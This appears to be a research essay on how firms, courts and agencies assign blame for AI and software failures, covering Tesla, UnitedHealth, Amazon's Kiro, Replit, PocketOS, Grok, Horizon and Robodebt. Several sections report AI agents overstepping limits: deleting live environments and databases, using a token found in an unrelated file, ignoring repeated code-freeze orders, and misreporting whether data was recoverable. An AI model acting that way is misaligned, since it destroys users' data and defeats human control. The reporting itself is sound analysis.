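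Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, but most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot were driving the car. Marquette Law School points out that a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing in most states, where a plaintiff who bears most of the fault usually loses the whole claim. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The same evidence about an operator can therefore reduce a developer's payment by two-thirds in one case and eliminate it in another.

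Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. She rejected a motion in which Tesla had called McGee the sole cause of the injuries. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

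Business groups, including an association of insurers, have also filed a brief supporting Tesla. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the car met the standards of 2019 and that no car of that time could have prevented the crash. It adds that a car that braked for objects outside its lane would sometimes have braked for nothing, which might have caused other accidents. The groups also argue that companies will add fewer safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

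Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. But General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention, since 2017. So at least two of the three features were available in 2019, even if uncommon. It is harder to say whether they would have prevented this crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and he could have driven just as badly in a car without driver assistance.

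### UnitedHealth's doctors

Tesla blamed a customer for a bad outcome. UnitedHealth, the American health insurer, also says that people rather than software were in charge, but it does so to show that nothing went wrong. The lawsuit against it concerns Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide federal health benefits, mostly to older people. Patients and the estates of patients who have died allege that UnitedHealth and a company it bought, naviHealth, used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage for care in nursing facilities.

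UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan for future care. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. They send doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors, who review each patient's records and decide.

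That account could win the case even if many of the denials were medically wrong. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. They rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians." If physicians really made the decisions, UnitedHealth kept that promise.

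A denial looks the same whether the physician studied the patient's records or simply accepted the program's estimate. The plaintiffs therefore asked for internal documents, and UnitedHealth objected to some requests because they rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict made coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later in the case and required the company to disclose much of what the plaintiffs wanted. This includes documents on:

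- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth
- reviews of nH Predict by the company's internal AI Review Board
- pay, performance evaluations and discipline for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations

UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code, data or rules. The records on pay and discipline may be more useful. If the company penalized staff who departed from the program's estimates, the physicians may have had little real authority to overrule it. The loan officer who had to write a page to disagree with the model was in a similar position.

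The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the figure does not show how much nH Predict contributed.

No court has yet decided who or what made the decisions. The suit dates from November 2023, although social media posts presented it as breaking news (Potter, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). In 2026, UnitedHealth tried to add a filed-rate defense, which limits challenges to prices that regulators have approved. The plaintiffs objected that the company could have raised it months earlier (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to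 Amend*, 2026). They have until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### Contracts and insurance

Contracts and insurance determine how much of a judgment a company pays. Software vendors commonly limit what they owe a business customer, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. They may also promise an indemnity, which covers the customer's losses from certain kinds of claims. AI vendors often offer one for copyright claims, but their contracts may also make the customer responsible for checking the AI's output. A customer with such a contract recovers little by proving that the AI was wrong, and perhaps nothing if its own employee failed to check.

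Insurance has recently made blaming the AI more expensive. Many businesses have commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people, damage to their property and some other harms, such as defamation. These policies traditionally did not mention AI. Fenwick, a law firm, explains that other types of policy could also cover AI losses without naming them. Cyber insurance could cover a data breach, and technology companies' professional liability insurance could cover a software failure.

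In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. A narrower version, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage only for defamation and similar harms.

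Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes these forms' definition, which covers any system that learns from data and can produce content or "responses," such as text and code. Most AI agents and chatbots fit. A program that only produces a credit score might not, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

AI exclusions are optional for insurers, so coverage varies between businesses, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. But the Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers file with state regulators to use them. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, from an Australian trade publication, also reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to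 adopting them.

Insurance policies that exclude losses "arising out of" AI still cover ordinary carelessness by employees, so a business with such a policy has a reason to describe a loss as human error. This may not work, because American courts often interpret "arising out of" broadly, and an AI's mistake is still a cause of the loss even if an employee approved it. But courts also tend to resolve unclear exclusions in favor of the policyholder.

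The injured person may want the same description. In most states, an insurer's duty to pay for a defense depends on what the plaintiff alleges. A plaintiff who hopes to collect from an insurer has a reason to allege that an employee was careless and say as little as possible about the AI.

### One claim under two labels

Suppose a hotel uses a vendor's generative AI agent to manage its hot water. One evening, when the rooms are full, the agent proposes heating the water to 70°C to kill bacteria, which is a normal procedure only when the rooms are empty. The duty manager approves the proposal on her phone without reading it closely, and the water scalds a guest in the shower. The guest sues the hotel and wins $1 million.

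The hotel's liability policy has a $25,000 deductible and the broad AI exclusion. Under its contract, the vendor pays at most one year's fees, which is $120,000. The table shows what the hotel pays if its insurer and vendor both accept its explanation.

| | "The AI did it" | "The manager did it" |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel owes the guest | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Insurer pays | $0 | $975,000 |
| Vendor pays | $120,000 | $0 |
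| Hotel's final cost | $880,000 | $25,000 |

The guest receives the same amount either way, but the hotel saves $855,000 by blaming its manager. Without the exclusion, the insurer would cover the loss under either explanation, and the hotel would have almost no financial reason to prefer one.

The insurer will probably examine the agent's logs and argue that the injury arose out of AI. If it wins, and the hotel has by then lost its chance to claim from the vendor, the hotel pays the full $1 million. Even so, blaming the manager is the cheaper choice on average unless the insurer has at least an 88% chance of winning. If the hotel can still collect the $120,000 afterward, it loses nothing by trying. (Lying to the insurer is different, because it could void the policy. But the hotel does not have to lie, since the manager did approve the proposal.)

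A contract in which the vendor promised to cover all injury claims caused by the agent's errors would reverse the incentive. The hotel would then pay nothing if it blamed the AI and at least $25,000 if it blamed the manager.

If the hotel were in the EU and the new directive applied, the guest could sue the vendor instead. If the guest established that the agent was defective, the vendor would owe full compensation despite the manager's approval, and the $120,000 limit would not apply to the guest. The vendor might then try to recover part of the money from the hotel, which would restart the dispute over the manager between the two companies and their insurers.

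### How much of each escape remains

Companies now gain very little in court by claiming that an AI system was itself responsible. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Those arguments require evidence about testing and supervision, so a company that uses them has to explain its own decisions. In principle, companies that tested their systems properly also benefit from these arguments.

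Blaming the operator is worth much more to an American developer, and it can distort its design decisions. Suppose a developer expects its machines to injure ten bystanders a year, at $1 million each, in a state where each party pays only its own share of the damages. If the machines run unsupervised and the developer bears all the fault, it owes $10 million. Suppose it then requires its customers to provide operators, who prevent none of the injuries. If juries divide the fault as the jury did in Benavides, the developer owes $3.3 million.

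The experiments on manual modes suggest that juries might do so even if the operator had no real chance to intervene. The developer would save $6.7 million a year without making anyone safer. Under the European directive, it would still owe the injured bystanders the full $10 million if its machines were defective. It could try to recover some of that from the operators or their employers, but would bear the loss if they could not pay.

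This example is deliberately extreme, because real operators prevent some accidents. Punitive damages can also cancel the savings if a jury learns that the developer knew its operators could not keep up. Whether that threat is credible depends partly on the appeal in Benavides. If the court upholds the award, developers will have a strong reason to study how people use their systems and to fix the problems they find. A ruling that McGee was the sole cause would make blaming the operator an even better defense.

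A developer can't blame the operator if it removes that role, as Tesla intends to do with its robotaxis. Passengers don't control the car, so the company would have to defend the system itself or blame another road user. Most workplaces are adding AI agents but keeping an employee to approve the results. The employer remains liable for that employee's mistakes and, if its insurance policy excludes AI, may prefer to call them human error.

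## Case reports from companies

Air Canada and UnitedHealth had to defend their explanations before a tribunal or a court. Most companies explain an AI failure only in a blog post or a statement to reporters, and nobody can order them to hand over the logs. However, Amazon's own employees contradicted its account of an outage in December 2025, so there are two accounts to compare.

### Amazon and Kiro

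Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other businesses. In July 2025 Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes software. Amazon's own engineers use Kiro and other companies can subscribe to it, so Amazon is both developer and deployer. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, managers set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely.

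In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment," the setup in which the system ran, causing a 13-hour interruption. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. Here the agent had the same broad permissions as the engineer using it, so it could act without approval. A senior AWS employee called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable."

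Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." It wrote that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with an engineer working by hand. It said the outage had affected only the service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence." CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro, by default, requests authorization before it does anything.

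The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Amazon neither mentions nor denies the deletion in its post, and the employees agree that the permissions were too broad. By the causal test that Porter and colleagues use, the broad permissions and the agent's choice were both causes. If the permissions had been narrower, the agent would have had to ask first, and somebody might have refused. There would have been no outage if the agent had made a more cautious choice with the same permissions.

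Amazon's argument that any tool could have done the same shows only that this kind of outage doesn't require an AI. Amazon would be right that the AI's involvement was a coincidence only if Kiro were no more likely than an engineer to delete a live system. If an engineer with these permissions made that mistake once in 10,000 tasks and the agent made it once in 500, a person could still cause such an outage, but 19 out of 20 of the agent's outages would be avoided if engineers did the same tasks. Amazon has many engineers using Kiro and could probably estimate both rates, but its post gives neither. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon also wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it.

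"User error" is also an odd name for what Amazon described. Amazon didn't say in its post who misconfigured the access controls, or whether the engineer knew that the agent could act without approval. Management is normally responsible for deciding what an agent may do to a live system, and Amazon responded as one would expect after an organizational failure, with a new rule requiring peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The rule should help whether a person or an agent makes the next mistake, but it doesn't make Kiro less likely to propose a deletion.

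Amazon also wrote that the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false." An AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon was therefore denying only that the event affected AWS, but a reader of the blog post could easily have concluded that no second event had happened.

Amazon's choice fits the prediction that a company selling its own agent will blame an employee to protect sales. Engadget notes that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025. Amazon wasn't selling that software as an AI agent, so the admission threatened fewer sales. But the simplest explanation for the difference is that a bug really did cause the October outage, and two outages are too few to confirm or rule out the prediction.

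### The retail outages of March 2026

A few weeks later, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity failures in one week. During one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the site's recent problems. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also said Amazon had not fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI.

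Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that somebody deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting, and cites the Financial Times as having seen both versions. An editor might have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong, and outsiders can't tell which.

Amazon answered that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code and that only one had involved AI tools, with a cause "unrelated to AI." In the same statement, it said that an AI tool had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki and that an engineer had followed it. Amazon's systems had then let the mistake spread further than it should have. If a colleague had given the engineer the same advice, few people would call the colleague unrelated to the outage. By Amazon's own account, the AI tool was one of several causes, along with the outdated wiki page,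 the engineer's trust in the advice and weak limits on how far a mistake could spread.

The rest of Amazon's rebuttal is harder to dismiss. Amazon's count covers one week of outages, while the briefing note covered several months, so both could be accurate. The company also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

The two sides also disagree about the remedy. According to the Financial Times, the note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports a narrower denial, in which Amazon disputes only that such engineers need approval for every AI-assisted change.

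Some engineers had a different explanation, telling the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon, which had eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputed that the cuts had caused more outages. Of the explanations given, this one would have been the most awkward for senior managers, because updating a wiki would not fix the problem and they had ordered the cuts themselves.

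### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using it to build an app. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

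Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted the data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible." He did not blame the customer, contrary to the theory's prediction for vendors. He offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025), and announced several fixes. The most important was to give every app separate databases for development and live data, so that an agent working on the development database could not damage the live one.

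In its published account, SaaStr spread the blame more widely. It wrote that the agent ignored instructions and "lied" about whether the data could be recovered, but it called the shared database the biggest issue. The vendor and the customer therefore agreed on the main design fault. SaaStr also asked whether it was itself at fault for never suspecting that the two databases were the same.

Replit had good reasons to be candid. Lemkin had already posted screenshots of the agent's messages, so a denial would have been easy to contradict. Replit could also repair the fault quickly. The repair, a separate database, limits the damage the agent can do but does not fix the flaw in the model. The agent ignored eleven instructions and may still ignore others. SaaStr doubted that even Replit's new planning mode, which lets the agent discuss changes but not make them, would enforce a code freeze.

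### Customers who blame the vendors

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was much angrier with his vendors. His company makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 an agent from the coding company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent had been working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It found a token (a key that lets software issue commands) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

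In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane called the data loss "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure." He argued that Cursor had advertised safeguards that did not work. He blamed Railway for deleting data without asking for confirmation, storing backups in the same volume as the originals, and giving every token full permissions. He had created the token used in the deletion to manage web addresses, and wrote that Railway never warned him it could also delete data.

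Crane's account may be accurate, but he said little about his own choices. His company had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and its most recent usable backup outside the deleted volume was three months old. He also had reasons to stress what the vendors had done, since his customers had lost three months of bookings and he had already contacted a lawyer.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab acknowledged that users of the company's website had 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the route the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway changed this within days and recovered all of the customer's data. It rejected the claim about tokens because customers could already create ones limited to a single project, but it admitted that its design made the most powerful kind the easiest to create.

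Railway's post also blames the agent, which nobody had told to delete anything. Blaming it did Railway little harm because the agent was another company's product. The post recommends Railway's own agent and other tools as safer ways to work. But Railway needs customers who use AI agents, and the post assures them that none of this is "a knock on agents."

Crane and Lemkin both quoted what the agents wrote afterward about what they had done. Crane's agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane presented the list as a confession. Such texts are weak evidence of why an agent did something, because a language model responding to an accusation can write a plausible admission whether or not it is accurate. Lemkin's agent also told him that he could not recover his data, but he did. Railway's record of the deletion command is better evidence of what happened, though it doesn't show why.

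The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision," but the entry is an AI-generated summary, and no independent investigator has examined the case.

In October 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and worked without supervision. Headlines blamed the agent, but somebody gave it that access. A finished season should also survive the loss of one server if the producers keep a copy elsewhere.

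### xAI's explanations for Grok

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. Newsday reported that xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to respond in a specific way on a political topic. The company did not name the employee, according to WSVN, and promised to publish the instructions it gives Grok.

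Blaming an unauthorized change is more credible than blaming the model, because a chatbot that suddenly raises one topic everywhere has probably been instructed to do so. But The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. A company can plausibly blame one employee for the first incident, but after a second one three months later, the more useful explanation is that xAI still let individual employees change what a public chatbot says without an effective check.

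In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Musk first wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts," which put part of the blame on users. Yet Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some of the posts contained Nazi references no user had asked for. A few days later, xAI apologized and blamed a code update that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X. The company said the update was "independent of the underlying language model," according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

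That phrase protected the product that xAI sells to other businesses. It also left out xAI's own decision to change Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, a report for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) found that the new version told Grok to "not shy away from" politically incorrect claims, and concluded that Grok's training and instructions had both probably contributed.

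An outsider could test xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the underlying model by giving the same code and instructions to several other models. If they all praised Hitler, the model would matter little, but if only Grok did, its training would be part of the cause.

### Deloitte's refund

The consulting firm Deloitte was selling its own expertise rather than an AI system when its Australian branch wrote a report for the country's employment department in 2025. The fee was about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version with a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final installment of its fee and maintained that the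 errors did not affect its findings.

Deloitte did not publicly blame the AI, even though language models are known to invent references and the department itself had licensed the tool. It also did not publicly name a careless consultant. Either explanation would have hurt the firm, because its clients pay for expert judgment. They would have asked how much of the work the experts had done if it blamed the AI, or who had checked the work if it blamed a consultant. The cost model assumes that an organization must name some cause, but Deloitte could settle with its client and say very little.

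### Layoffs attributed to AI

Companies can also use AI to explain decisions that don't involve an AI failure. A chief executive who hired too many people looks better if he says that AI now does their work. Roytburg describes statements that might fit this pattern. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey's payments company Block cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its staff, and Dorsey linked the decision to productivity gains from AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in June 2025 that AI would reduce the company's need for staff. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs that October, he instead blamed "culture" and said that the company had grown too fast during the pandemic, while another company memo cited "transformative technology." Roytburg also cites research by Anthropic in which AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics but was automating only about 33%. That gap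 suggests that some companies cut jobs before AI could replace them. But 33% is a large share, AI has improved a great deal since then, and a company may reasonably cut jobs in advance. Jassy's October remarks also went against the pattern, since he admitted to overexpansion when he could have blamed AI. Checking which of the laid-off workers' tasks went to AI and which went to the remaining employees would be a better test than comparing executives' statements.

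### The cases side by side

| Case and position | Cause named | Apparent gain | Independent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, December 2025: builds, uses and sells the agent | User error, "not AI" | Protects sales of Kiro | None; employees say Kiro deleted the environment |
| Amazon, March 2026: uses AI tools and sells them | A team's error, "unrelated to AI" | Protects its AI products and its push to use them | None; an internal note listed AI-assisted changes as a factor |
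| Replit: sells the agent | The agent and Replit's own design | Reassures customers with a quick repair | None; the customer identified the same design fault |
| PocketOS: customer | Cursor's and Railway's safeguards | Reassures its own customers and supports a legal claim | None; Railway confirmed some of the design faults |
| Railway: hosts the data | The agent and Railway's own design | Promotes its safer tools | None; the customer also blamed the missing confirmation step |
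| xAI, May 2025: builds and sells the model | An employee's unauthorized change | Limits the problem to one person | None on the change itself |
| xAI, July 2025: builds and sells the model | A code update, not the model | Protects the model's reputation | A fact-checker found that xAI's own instructions had probably contributed |
| Deloitte: sells expertise | None in public | Avoids questions about who did the work | A researcher found invented references |

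The last column is the weakest because no outside body with the power to demand logs investigated any of these cases. Most of the checks come instead from employees, customers and journalists. When a vendor and its customer both published accounts, they agreed on more than the theory predicts. Replit and Railway each admitted a design fault that they could fix in days. They might have been less forthcoming about a fault that required them to retrain a model or abandon a product.

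These cases can't show how often companies choose each explanation. They became known because employees leaked documents, a customer was angry or the failure happened in public. Vendors might, for example, apologize to and pay 80 of 100 affected customers, who say nothing, and blame the other 20, who complain online. Anyone who studied only the complaints would conclude that vendors always blame their customers. Confidential settlements could bias the sample the other way if they hide the cases in which vendors behaved worst.

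Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* gathers 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without any attacker, but Cyera sells AI security products and so has a reason to look for such cases. Journalists also have little interest in an engineer who deletes a database by hand. Without a count of those ordinary mistakes, nobody can tell from published cases, however many there are, whether an agent is more dangerous than an engineer with the same permissions.

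## Case reports from public agencies and courts

Public agencies' explanations are easier to check than Amazon's or xAI's, because courts, public inquiries and parliamentary committees can often make officials produce documents and answer questions. The best-documented cases did not involve AI. The British Post Office's Horizon was ordinary accounting software, a statistical formula produced England's 2020 exam grades, and Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic. But in all three, officials relied on computer output that the people affected could not easily challenge. Generative AI was involved more recently in a police report on football fans and two American court orders.

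### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office is a state-owned company, and self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. From about 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted the sub-postmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that prosecutors relied on Horizon's data to prove that the losses were real. According to Asian Trader, about 1,000 people were prosecuted, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted.

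A change in the law made these prosecutions easier. Until 2000, anyone who used computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts returned to what the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls a "rebuttable presumption" that the computer was operating correctly. According to the Expert Witness Institute, if a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

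Suppose Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, shows £20,000 missing from a branch. The prosecutor produces the printout, and the sub-postmaster says she took nothing. To rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly, she needs records of Horizon's errors, but Fujitsu and the Post Office hold them. Without those records, the only explanation left is that someone at the branch took the money. Elish described the same logic in aviation's rules on autopilots.

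Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010 but never got the full records she had asked for. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In the cost model, the presumption kept q, the risk of contradiction, very low for the Post Office. F, the cost of admitting a fault, rose with each conviction because an admission would cast doubt on all the earlier ones.

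The sub-postmasters eventually got the evidence through a civil lawsuit brought by 555 of them. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024 without reviewing them one by one. That may have cleared a few guilty people, but individual appeals would have taken years.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) began in September 2020 and could compel witnesses and documents from June 2021. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He was satisfied that senior and less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*). Yet the Post Office "maintained a fiction" that Horizon was accurate (STV News, *Post Office Inquiry*).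 At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The second volume is expected in 2026 (Post Office, *Horizon & Inquiry*).

Reform of the presumption has been slow. In November 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists submitted proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested. These became the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The ministry did not ask for wider views until January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It stopped taking responses that April and had listed no outcome by September 2026, so the presumption apparently remains in force.

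The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. Without such a limit, prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every camera and breath-testing machine. Probable Futures, a group of academics, wants developers and prosecutors to bear the burden of proving that a system is reliable.

The presumption fits AI even less well than it fitted Horizon. A face-recognition system can be "operating correctly" when it identifies the wrong person, just like the tumor detector that errs at exactly its expected rate.

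### The "mutant algorithm"

The Post Office blamed people to protect a computer system. In August 2020, Britain's prime minister did the reverse.

The government canceled England's school exams in summer 2020 because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to ensure as far as possible that grades followed a similar distribution to earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Because teachers tend to be generous, Ofqual's formula ignored their grades in larger classes. It calculated how many of each grade to award from the school's past results, adjusted for the pupils' earlier exam scores, and assigned the grades in order of rank. If one chemistry pupil in 20 usually failed at a school, the pupil ranked last was likely to fail, even if the teacher had submitted a C.

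On August 13, pupils learned that the formula had lowered almost 40% of the teachers' grades for A-levels, the exams that determine university places. It had used the teachers' grades for very small classes, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common. After four days of protests, the government let pupils have their teacher's grade if it was higher. On August 26, Boris Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

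The formula was a fixed calculation that largely produced the result Williamson had asked for, although the word "mutant" suggests that it had changed by itself. It kept the share of top A-level grades close to the previous year's 25%. With the teachers' grades, that share rose to about 38%. Johnson's explanation left out the minister who had chosen the aim, which makes it a clear example of what Hood calls a presentational strategy.

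Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave Parliament's education committee a different account a week later. He said Ofqual had first advised holding socially distanced exams, and that Williamson had decided on calculated grades without consulting it further. Taylor had his own reasons to blame the minister, but he accepted that Ofqual had been wrong to think the public would tolerate the results. The Office for Statistics Regulation, an independent watchdog, concluded in 2021 that it would have been extremely difficult to win public confidence with any statistical model in these circumstances.

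Williamson's aim was defensible, since universities and employers need to compare pupils from different years. Ministers could accurately have said that they put consistent standards ahead of fairness to individual pupils, and changed their minds when they saw the results. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned and Johnson removed the education department's most senior civil servant, but Williamson kept his job for another year.

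### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays many benefits every two weeks and reduces them according to what the recipient earned in those two weeks. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not provide payslips or other proof, the system spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the average.

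Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit and truthfully reports this, so she owes nothing. But the system averages her annual earnings of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and issues a demand for A$5,850.

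The computer did this arithmetic correctly. The fault was the decision to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, and to make the recipient disprove it. Some recipients had to find payslips that were years old. Like the sub-postmasters, they had to dispute a computer's figures, often without the evidence they needed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on income averaging. Cabinet nevertheless approved a proposal in 2015 stating that no new legislation was necessary. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had failed to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department that operated the scheme, did nothing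 of substance when she encountered information that exposed the scheme's illegality. Morrison rejected the findings about him.

Ministers did not blame automation for Robodebt while the scheme was running, although the name, which critics coined, suggests a robot was at fault. When complaints spread in early 2017, ministers insisted that the system was working. Automation instead helped them by making a disputed legal decision look like a routine calculation. The government conceded that income averaging could not support a debt only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

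This case fits the prediction that an agency will deny a fault when admitting it would mean reopening every past decision. It fits the prediction about blaming the software less well, because ministers first defended the calculation and then conceded a legal point. Holmes's inquiry was the first to set out in detail who had made the decisions.

### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

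In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the city council on stadium events, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a report for a later meeting of the group, the force wrote that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United in November 2023, but the two clubs had not played that match.

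The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave Parliament three explanations in six weeks. On December 1 he told the Home Affairs Committee that the error came from "social media scraping." When a member asked whether the force had done an AI search, he replied, "No, not at all," according to the UK Parliament transcript. On January 6 he said the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. On January 12 he wrote to the committee that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

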